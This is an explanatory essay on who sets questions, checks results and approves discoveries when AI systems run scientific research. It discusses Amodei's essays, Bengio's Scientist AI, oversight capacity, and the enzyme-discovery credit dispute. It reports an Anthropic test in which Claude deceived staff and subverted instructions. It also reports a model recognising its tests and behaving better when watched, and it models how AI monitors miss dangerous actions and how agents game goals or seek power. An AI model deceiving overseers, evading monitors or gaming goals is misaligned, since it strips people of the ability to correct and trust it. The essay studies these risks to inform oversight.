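In the January essay, Amodei returns to the "country of geniuses" from the viewpoint of a national security adviser. He imagines 50 million of them appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, with motives that could be anything from "completely pliant and obedient" to "strange and alien". The adviser needs to know what the geniuses want if they have aims of their own. Amodei describes geniuses who simply follow instructions as "essentially a country of mercenaries".

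Amodei compares AIs that follow instructions to mercenaries, who fight for whoever pays them. He first considers terrorists who get some of the AI geniuses to work for them, and then a dictator or rogue company that built and controls the whole country of geniuses. The comparison also applies to ordinary science. A mercenary biologist would work as hard on baldness as on malaria, so people would still choose between them, but only the AI's owner and paying customers would have a say.

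Amodei accepts that this applies to his own industry. He ranks AI companies fourth among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large datacenters. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance is enough to control them. Among other things, he suggests that companies publicly commit not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. This would matter for research because, without such a rule, one executive could put a million copies of an AI to work on a favourite problem without telling anyone.

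Anthropic is aiming for an AI that behaves like an employee with principles, neither obeying every order nor acting only on its own values. The company's constitution mostly describes the values and character the AI should have and explains why. A virtual biologist trained this way might refuse to hide a bad trial result even if its employer asked it to.

But an AI that can refuse wrong orders on principle may also refuse right ones by mistake. In an artificial test, Anthropic gave Claude training data suggesting that the company was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees and subverted their instructions because it believed it should undermine evil people.

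Ownership remains in this version too, because somebody has to write the constitution. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critical piece from November 2026, recalls that Anthropic and a nonprofit convened about 1,000 Americans to help update it. Obsolete dismisses this as dressed-up "market research", since the company decides whether to use the answers. In a February 2026 podcast, Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into the constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislation is so slow. That September, he told CBS he would like some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, and that setting it up would be "the work of years".

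Obsolete concludes that Amodei thinks he should have a primary say because his company is best at building the technology. This goes further than what he says in interviews. When CBS asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would, to "the right combination of governments", though he then hesitated over the words "handing over". The complaint about timing is stronger, because if powerful AI is a year or two away and joint oversight takes several years, the companies will direct the first virtual scientists by default.

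### Would the AIs "decide to greatly improve our lives"?

*Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment* (AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 article in *The Atlantic* that traces AI utopianism back to nuclear utopianism. In the magazine's reading of Amodei's 2024 essay, AIs with access to the physical world could do a lot of mischief, but well-made ones "will decide to greatly improve our lives". On this reading, such AIs wouldn't need orders, because they would help people of their own accord.

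The essay offers some support for this. Its title comes from a Richard Brautigan poem in which machines watch over people. Amodei also writes that the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, has principles "not unlike" the ones he sets out. Obsolete points out that in the Culture, vastly intelligent AIs called Minds make the major decisions, including those about the society's values, while people live pleasant lives without much say. In his chapter on work, Amodei also mentions a possible economy in which AI systems would decide what to reward in people and hand out resources accordingly, using judgement ultimately derived from human values.

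But Amodei offers that economy as one idea among several, and warns that all of them have "tons of possible problems". He never writes that AIs will decide to cure diseases. In his definition they carry out tasks that somebody sets, and he expects the good outcome to take a huge effort by many people. The only wish he attributes to an aligned AI is not to do certain harmful things. *The Atlantic* therefore overstates what he wrote. He describes millions of workers in detail without saying who employs them, though, so readers can easily assume that they act on their own initiative.

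On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei believe people will and should hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that a company spokesperson disputed this and said Amodei has consistently championed human supervision. An old internal Anthropic slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". One slide is weak evidence of what a company believes, especially since the sentence Obsolete quotes from it is a question and may have been partly a joke.

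Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes a post in which he wrote that people have defended autocracy since antiquity by claiming that it makes better or faster decisions. Even if it did, he thinks nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he considers the same argument decisive against government by AI. But he distinguished governing from the "more prosaic" automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car or "designing a cancer drug".

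The distinction works well for one drug. If a person has chosen the cancer and a regulator will judge the drug, an AI that designs the molecule isn't governing anybody. The distinction works less well for a country of virtual scientists. If 100,000 AIs each design a drug and decide which patients to design it for, their decisions together amount to a research agenda, even though no single decision looks like an act of government.

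CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that, in the same reply, Amodei also said no single decision-maker should settle how much autonomy AI gets. He would divide these decisions among governments, society, AI companies and individuals, depending on the application. That is sensible, but it doesn't yet specify who would decide what in a laboratory.

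### Formal and real control

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority in a company, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information, so an overloaded boss can keep full formal authority while losing most of the real authority.

This could happen with AI at a hypothetical research company where 100 human reviewers can veto anything the AIs propose. Each reviewer works 40 hours a week and spends 30 minutes on each decision, so they can handle 8,000 decisions a week. The AIs run 100,000 projects in parallel, and each project needs one decision a week. The reviewers have the right to stop any of these projects, but each week they have no time to review 92,000 of them, or 92 percent.

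There are several ways to use the reviewers' time better. To compare them, suppose that each project lasts 50 weeks and that 1,000 of each week's 100,000 decisions are dangerous, for instance because they would expose a technician to a poison. Suppose also that the reviewers recognize every dangerous decision they see. The company could:

- have people approve each project's goal at the start, and leave the weekly decisions to the AI
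- review by risk, using a program that flags 90 percent of the dangerous decisions and, by mistake, 5 percent of the harmless ones
- review a random sample
- slow the research until people can review everything.

| Remedy | Reviews per week | Dangerous decisions that get through each week |
|---|---|---|
| Approving goals only | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewing by risk | 5,850 | 100 |
| Random sampling | 8,000 | 920 |
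| Slowing the work | 8,000 | 0 |

Approving goals takes so little time that reviewers could spend two hours on each one. This would keep people in control of the research agenda better than any of the other remedies. But a goal rarely captures everything people care about. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare this to the law, where someone with enough to gain will find a way to follow the letter of a rule but not its spirit. An AI given the goal of slowing the loss of kidney function in a trial could meet it by enrolling healthier patients.

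Reviewing by risk looks best in the table if the company won't accept a slowdown, but its result depends on the program that flags decisions. With 100,000 decisions a week, that program would have to be an AI. Amodei warns that AI systems across the industry share training methods, so they may fail in the same way. If the program makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks, it could miss nearly all of the dangerous decisions. The company could use its 2,150 spare reviews to check a random sample of the decisions the program passed. This would find only about two of the 100 missed cases a week, but if reviewers suddenly found 20, the company would know that the program had stopped working.

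Sampling can reveal a common fault, but it is unlikely to prevent a rare disaster. The reviewers in the example would find about 80 dangerous decisions a week and quickly learn that something was wrong, but each dangerous decision would have a 92 percent chance of getting through. Sampling does have one advantage over announced tests, which is that the AI can't predict which decisions reviewers will check if they draw the sample only after it has decided. This matters because a model that detects that it is being watched may behave better than usual, and Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's tests as tests.

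Slowing the work means deciding on each project every 12.5 weeks instead of every week. This would severely delay research done on a computer, but it might not delay animal research at all, because the experiments take months anyway. If each project needed only one decision a year, 100,000 projects would require about 1,900 decisions a week, and the 100 reviewers could spend two hours on each.

The company could also hire more people. With 1,250 reviewers, it could spend half an hour on every weekly decision, which seems affordable for a business that runs 100,000 research projects. But half an hour may not be enough to understand a decision by a system smarter than a Nobel laureate. If each decision took two working days to understand, the company would need 40,000 reviewers with a rare level of expertise. A reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal can still reject it, but without a reason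 to prefer one proposal to another, she will probably approve whatever the AI recommends.

Amodei has a similar worry about AI research itself. According to CIOL, he said that AI systems building better AI systems could move faster than people can understand, supervise or control. He also said that Anthropic doesn't expect Claude to build its successors safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Finally, he cautioned against relying too heavily on AI-generated safety research, because the systems may not be trustworthy. These are good reasons to give people real control rather than a formal veto, and the first two apply most strongly where experiments are quick.

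### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, wants to build a different kind of system, which he and his colleagues call "Scientist AI". It would explain and predict the world but have no goals to pursue in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

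Bengio and colleagues want a system that answers questions and leaves the action to others. This is almost the opposite of Amodei's virtual biologist, since he specifies that powerful AI "does not just passively answer questions". They argue that nobody yet knows how to set an AI agent's goals so that it avoids unwanted behaviour, and that even harmless goals can lead an agent to seek power or protect itself, because both help with almost any goal.

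A system without goals could still help to choose experiments. Suppose it considers two explanations of a disease equally likely, a faulty protein and a virus. It predicts a 90 percent chance that removing the protein from mice would prevent the disease if the protein is to blame, and a 10 percent chance if the virus is. A cheaper test on cells has a 60 percent chance of a positive result if the protein is to blame, and a 40 percent chance if the virus is. If the mice stay healthy, the probability that the protein is to blame rises from 50 to 90 percent. A positive result in the cells would raise it only to 60 percent. Researchers would learn more from the mouse experiment, and the system can report this without wanting the disease cured. A person then decides whether the extra information is worth the money, the time and the mice.

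Even a prediction can affect the world. If the system forecast that a line of research would fail, funders might abandon it and cause the failure. Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid this by having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. They would also keep its training separate from its effects on the real world, so that it couldn't learn to make its own forecasts come true. These are still plans, and no evidence yet shows that they would work in a system at the level of a Nobel laureate.

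The main objection to Scientist AI is that it is slower than an agent, because a person has to order each experiment. Bengio and colleagues think it could still dramatically accelerate science. They may well be right about slow biology, where a month of human thought matters little because each experiment takes a year. But where an experiment takes a day, waiting a month for each decision would take up most of the project. A company that used agents for such work would finish far ahead of one that didn't, and Bengio and colleagues recognize that competitive pressure makes developers less cautious.

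Scientist AI's safety also depends on how people use it. A company could connect it to laboratory robots and automatically run whichever experiment it rated most informative. The combined system would then act on its own, even though the part that makes the predictions had no goals. Scientists who always followed the top recommendation would produce much the same result more slowly. Scientist AI's lack of goals also wouldn't stop its owner from asking it how to make a poison, so the problem of the mercenaries remains.

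Bengio and colleagues expect some developers to build agents anyway, and they suggest using Scientist AI to check them. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was above a set limit. In the invented company, it could replace the program that flags dangerous decisions. It should have less reason to let an agent's mistakes through, because it would have no goals of its own. But someone would still have to set the limit. If the limit for a fatal accident were one in a million per decision, 100,000 decisions a week could mean about five deaths a year.

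## Who has set the questions and checked the answers so far?

In nearly every documented case of AI-run research up to late 2026, people chose the question and an AI did much of the work that followed. The cases differ more in who checked the answer. In some, a computer program, an outside laboratory or the scientists who had asked the question checked it, and in others only the company that had built the AI did.

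Google's AI co-scientist, the agent that Penadés asked about antibiotic resistance, is one of two early examples from 2025. It proposes hypotheses, criticizes them and ranks them. Its top-ranked explanation was that pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria in shells fitted with tails from different viruses. Penadés's group had already confirmed this in unpublished experiments. This was an unusually good check, because nobody could have adjusted the experiments to suit the AI's answer. But *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the AI's material included a clue, an earlier paper by the same group about how such DNA takes tails from viruses.

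FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organization in San Francisco, built the other system, Robin. Its researchers chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the laboratory tests, and Robin analysed the data and planned the next round. It selected ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. The drug worked in cultured cells, but that does not show it would protect patients' sight.

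The table lists these two cases and later ones. Lean, which appears twice, is a computer language for writing proofs that a program can check.

| Case | Who posed the question | Who ran the work | Who checked it | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist, Google, 2025 | Penadés | The AI proposed explanations | Penadés's group, which had already done the experiments | The top explanation matched the group's result |
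| Robin, FutureHouse, 2025 | FutureHouse's researchers | The AI planned and analysed, and people did the experiments | FutureHouse's researchers, in cell cultures | A possible new use for a glaucoma drug |
| Two questions in AI research, July 2026 | The authors of unpublished papers | AI agents | The same authors | The authors rejected both results |
| Protein design, Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Claude | Two outside laboratories | Proteins that bind to their targets |
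| Erdős problems, Epoch AI, September 2026 | Paul Erdős, with Epoch AI selecting 68 problems | AI models on a fixed budget | Epoch AI | 2 of 68 solved |
| Enzyme search, Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic's biologists | Claude searched, and people did the experiments | Anthropic's biologists | An enzyme system of unknown function |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic | Pierre de Fermat, in the 1630s | Claude, over 11 days | Lean | A computer-checked proof of a known theorem |
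| 722 mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI, October 2026 | Mathematicians, at least for the famous problems | An unreleased OpenAI model | Lean, for many of them | Results that range up to special cases of famous conjectures |
| Vault particles, Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic's researchers, on a puzzle from 1986 | Claude searched, and people did the experiments | Anthropic's researchers | The particles' first known structure from outside plants and animals |

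Companies choose which of their successes to announce, so the table probably makes AI look more reliable than it is. The Erdős set is one of the few cases with a failure rate. In that run, the AI models solved about 3 percent of the problems Epoch AI selected from the hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Erdős left unsolved. It is unclear from the count of 722 manuscripts how many attempts failed.

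Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also reported a failure. They took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. The sample was tiny, and the reviewing authors may have preferred their own approach. But they had framed the questions, so few people could have judged better whether the agents had answered them.

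Anthropic's protein designs went through a more independent check. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) explains that people first wrote the working knowledge of such a project into one long prompt. Claude then ran the project from that prompt, which didn't specify which part of a target to attach to or what the binder should look like. Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, tested designs and reported that Claude's models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks. It also put the protein sequences and the data in a public database, where other scientists can examine them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the binders, but there was no outside peer review.

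The paper's first listed author is "Claude Science", Anthropic's research tool, followed by Shanehsazzadeh. Many journals refuse to list an AI as an author, because an author has to answer for any errors and an AI can't.

### The dispute over the enzymes

Credit became a much bigger issue a month later, on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced the first result from a small biology group it had set up that spring with its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described the discovery as autonomous, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

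The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them against viruses, and biotechnologists have made tools out of them. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how it ran:

1. The biologists gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of proteins.
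2. Agents running the Claude Mythos 5 model divided up the work. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went.
3. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, without human input, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes.
4. They filed 19 reports for people to review.

An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria, and consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a repeat. Yoon,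 Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that each repeat is about 200 DNA letters long. They also found that Claude noticed the pattern through signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the cell makes separate short RNAs from the row. In another group's published data, these made up as much as 8 percent of one phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But Anthropic hasn't shown what the system does, or even that the enzyme is active.

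Amodei presented the enzyme discovery to the UN Security Council the same day. He called it preliminary but said it might be a new mechanism for editing genes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report published by Scripps News. In that report, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they didn't demonstrate gene editing.

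Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to the *New York Times* account, carried by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he first came across them in jumbo phages in 2022, and his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He also briefly consulted for a biotechnology company, ReNegade Therapeutics, which filed a patent in 2023 on reverse transcriptases that included his. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others had been discussing the work with Mestre for years.

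Mestre's group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude for about three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons. A year before the announcement, his group had analysed the same published phage data that Anthropic's agents later retrieved, and had shared this unpublished analysis with Claude.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that it hadn't trained Claude on any transcripts of users' conversations, and that its biologists couldn't read them. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company had already acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme itself, and claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognize the repeats and the partner protein. Mestre says his group had found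 those more than a year earlier.

Mestre told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that he had no proof Claude had learned from his files. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and directed the search more closely, than the word "autonomous" suggests. He also denies that the system resembles CRISPR at all. He is winding down his projects with Claude and trying to move his work to open-source models.

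Coincidence is a reasonable third explanation. Many groups search the same public databases, and Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Similarly, a Lithuanian group led by Virginijus Šikšnys worked out how to cut DNA with CRISPR in 2012, at about the same time as Doudna and Charpentier, who later won the Nobel Prize.

Outsiders could partly test the more serious suspicion, that Mestre's drafts leaked to Mythos 5, by cutting the model off from all databases and asking it about unpublished details from the drafts. If it gave those details correctly, some of his work must have reached it. If it didn't, that would be only weak evidence against a leak, because a text can influence a model that can't recite it.

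### Who deserves the credit?

Anthropic's scientists chose the enzyme family and the database. According to The Irish Times, they also gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, but they didn't publish the exact prompts. By a rough calculation, their request for reverse transcriptases narrowed the search almost as much as the 949 agent sessions did. The request cut 1.9 billion clusters to about 200,000, a factor of about 9,500. Claude then cut the 200,000 to 19 reports, a factor of about 10,500.

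This doesn't measure merit, because noticing an odd repeat in raw DNA is much harder than naming a family of enzymes. But the family was a well-informed choice. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out in the CNN report carried by Scripps News that the lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in Doudna's laboratory. Finkelstein counts four of the six authors as senior molecular biologists and thinks AI tools do very good "grunt work" when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gives Claude more credit, because it got a broad instruction and had to judge for itself what was interesting.

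Both can be right, since the biologists set the question and an agent followed a lead they hadn't asked for. How much credit the agent deserves depends on the wording of the brief. Noticing the repeats took judgement if the biologists wrote only "find new systems", but the agent was following instructions if they added "look for repeats near the enzymes of jumbo phages". The missing prompts therefore matter a great deal. When an AI does the searching, the prompt is part of the method, which a paper on experiments has to describe in enough detail for others to repeat.

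Mestre also has a claim that doesn't depend on any leak. In science, the first to publish customarily gets most of the credit, which encourages people to share what they know. That custom depends on groups working at roughly comparable speeds. Mestre spent four years studying his enzymes, while Anthropic's agents found theirs in less than a day, and its biologists then needed at most a few months for the laboratory work. If the company that owns an AI can always publish first, careful scientists will have a reason to rush or to keep their work off its servers. Finkelstein expects many to hesitate to give such tools their unpublished results.

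Anthropic described its next biological finding more modestly. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles in the cells of many animals, and nobody knows what they are for. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), relaying a report in *Science*, says Claude helped search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein. The search found relatives in 29 large groups of bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers put candidate genes into the bacterium *E. coli*. Fifteen of the genes yielded a protein that could be purified, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles. The team worked out the structure of one particle, which has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault.

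This time, Anthropic wrote that Claude "helped at each step" and admitted that some of Claude's ideas were useless. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas wasn't surprised by the search result, because earlier studies had pointed to such proteins in bacteria. He thought the advance was the experiment, carried out by people, that showed the particles forming.

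### How AI companies measure their own research

Two companies have published measurements of who directs their research on AI itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. It uses a scale by Epoch AI, from AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives these definitions:

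- AL0: no AI is involved.
- AL3, "collaborates": the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises.
- AL5: the AI works with no person involved. It would identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and put that into use.

The two levels in between cover lighter kinds of help. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

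So people still write the high-level prompt for at least the great majority of the work. But the scale is a poor measure of who sets the agenda, because the choice of problem appears only at AL5, where the AI also does everything else. If an AI picked a company's research problems while people carried out and checked the work, the index would hardly rise. A company could also reach 100 percent at AL4 while people still chose every question.

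The index also relies on Claude to assess Claude's own share of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A biased rater would not easily explain a rise from 1 to 26 percent, unless the rater also changed. But nobody outside the company has checked the 26 percent figure. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, which could help.

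The same publication gives figures on supervision, which resemble those for the invented company with 100 reviewers. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in August out of over a billion decisions. A second system flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. Both systems check for dangerous behaviour, not whether the research is correct, and people see very little of what they check.

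OpenAI's research intern works under human direction on tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which would probably place it around AL3 or AL4. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. These figures are also self-reported, and both companies gain from appearing far ahead.

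### What it takes to accept a result

The AI executives hardly discuss in their essays who decides whether to accept a result. Altman expects systems that work out novel insights but doesn't say who would confirm that an insight is novel or correct. In Amodei's 2024 essay, the virtual biologist runs the experiments, and outsiders next have a say when they run and regulate clinical trials. Griffin and colleagues do count reliability among the risks of using AI in science.

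Formal proof is the most certain way to check an answer. In Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a strict language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof, whoever wrote it. Anthropic used this method for what it calls the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Hardly anyone doubted the theorem, since Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, but the point of the computer check was to let people believe the proof without trusting Claude.

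People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly typed the condition as "*n* is greater than 2 and less than 3". No whole number fits, so the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof. A mathematician would spot this mistake in a minute, but a similar one might be much harder to find in modern geometry, where a single statement can depend on hundreds of definitions.

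Lean also can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which was useful but not what the executive had announced.

Replication, in which other scientists repeat an experiment, is the usual test outside mathematics. It becomes more important when ideas are easy to produce. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses and a laboratory tests them all, with experiments that detect 80 percent of the correct ones and wrongly pass 5 percent of the others. The table shows the results if 1 in 100 hypotheses is correct and if 1 in 10 is.

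| | 1 in 100 correct | 1 in 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ideas that pass | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong ideas that pass | about 50 | 45 |
| Share of passing ideas that are correct | 14 percent | 64 percent |
| The same share after a second, independent test | 72 percent | 97 percent |

In the first column, six out of seven positive results are false. Repeating each positive experiment once mostly solves the problem, but only if somebody is willing to repeat 58 experiments, most of which will fail. An AI with better research taste would make this checking far more rewarding, because more of the ideas tested would be right.

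The third check is peer review, in which a journal asks two or three specialists to read a paper before publication. They look for mistakes, missing comparisons and earlier work the authors overlooked, but they rarely repeat the experiments or run the code. A reviewer like Shipman could have told Anthropic at once that others knew about the enzymes, even though nothing had been published.

Reviewers are bad at catching errors made before the analysis starts. Luebbert and her team asked several AI agents, including Claude and GPT, to collect sequences from a public database of viruses, and even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. A reviewer who saw only the finished charts could easily fail to notice that some viruses were missing. The team raised the accuracy to nearly 100 percent by giving the agents a conventional program that fetches the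 data the same way every time. So some of the checking can happen during the work, with little extra effort.

AI can also do some of the checking. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* describes a test in which Claude reviewed 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents at the drug company Enveda. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had already found, plus seven more, and cut the review time from more than 25 hours to under three. But the reviewers in that test had a known list to compare its findings with. When nobody knows the right answer, an AI reviewer may share the mistakes of the AI that did the research.

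### Seven years of reading

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, all written by a model it hadn't made public. Many come with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the company says the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

If a mathematician needed 20 hours to check one manuscript properly, checking all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person. With two reviewers for each manuscript, as many journals require, it would take about 14 years of work. If half the manuscripts had Lean proofs, and checking that each formal statement was the right one took only four hours, one reader could finish in a little over four years. Tens of thousands of mathematicians could easily share seven years of work, but a manuscript on the Hodge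 conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs a reader from a much smaller group, and these people have their own research to do. OpenAI could also release another 722 manuscripts long before they finished.

Laboratory tests are slower still. TechRadar reports that the company Divergence Labs used Claude to produce about 35,000 designs for antibodies against food allergy in one month. Another company, BigHat Biosciences, used automated equipment to make and test about 1,010 variants of two antibody fragments over ten weeks. At that pace, testing one month of Divergence's designs would take nearly seven years. Nobody would try to test them all, so somebody, or some program, had to decide which ones to test. Divergence's first experiments found 23 designs that did what the company wanted, and three of those seemed better than the standard drug at one part of the job.

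Automated laboratories will speed up experiments that robots can do in large numbers, but not slow animal studies. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how an OpenAI model designed experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and used the results to plan the next ones.

The time and effort needed to check answers can also affect which questions get asked. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent discoveries made with AI are in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics. Anthropic also published a guest essay by Matthew Schwartz on looking for "Claude-shaped" problems, those best suited to current tools. It is sensible for one scientist to choose such problems, but if most did, research would move towards questions with quick answers, and a treatment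 that takes ten years to test would have trouble competing, even if patients wanted it more.

### Output and understanding

A correct result can still leave scientists without understanding. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist, warned of this in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They think AI could lead to a science in which people produce more but understand less. People already tend to overestimate how well they understand something when they can easily look it up. Messeri and Crockett expect the same from scientists who rely on AI, and they describe three illusions:

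- Explanatory depth: scientists believe they understand a phenomenon because their AI predicts it well.
- Exploratory breadth: they believe they are testing every plausible hypothesis, when they are testing only those that suit the AI.
- Objectivity: they believe the AI has no point of view, although its data and its makers gave it one.

In 2024, this argument rested mainly on an analogy from psychology, with little direct evidence about scientists who use AI. Later evidence supports parts of it. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics, which fits the second illusion but doesn't show that the scientists were unaware of the narrowing.

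In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, two researchers working with Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a code library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Both groups finished in about the same time, but on a quiz about the library afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The experiment shows that people can produce working output with AI and learn less in the process. The task was short and most of the programmers were junior, so the result may not carry over to experienced scientists.

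Some of the cases in the table count against the most pessimistic version of the argument. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the participating authors weren't fooled by finished-looking work on their own questions. Anthropic admitted from the start that it didn't know what ART does, and Rome said the same of vaults. These scientists knew how little they understood, but they were also specialists who had spent years on their subjects, mostly without AI. A generation that learned its science by approving an AI's reports might find it harder to recognize what it doesn't understand.

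Sudre also fears that scientists will get lazy and stop using their own judgement about whether a result means anything, according to Scripps News, though he doesn't expect AI to push them out of discovery. In his experience, most of the work is turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Shen and Tamkin's study suggests one way to guard against this loss of judgement. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things, and didn't just have it write the code, did much better on the quiz than those who left the work to it.

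## Who decides that a discovery may be used?

Even when scientists accept that a new drug works, a company can't sell it until a regulator approves it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the drug and the European Commission makes the formal decision. Regulators in both places rely mainly on clinical trials, which usually have three phases. Phase I checks safety in a few dozen people, Phase II looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

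Amodei wants these agencies to approve drugs faster. He also wants governments to start approving AI models, much as they already approve aircraft.

### Drugs that barely work

In 2024, Amodei wrote that trials are slow largely because of the drugs being tested. The average cancer drug, he wrote, extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to find out whether it is worth taking. A drug that works really well gets through trials more easily, and he thought the whole process could then take about a year. He also blamed bureaucracy for unnecessary delay, citing the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months to approve and in his view arguably should have taken about two.

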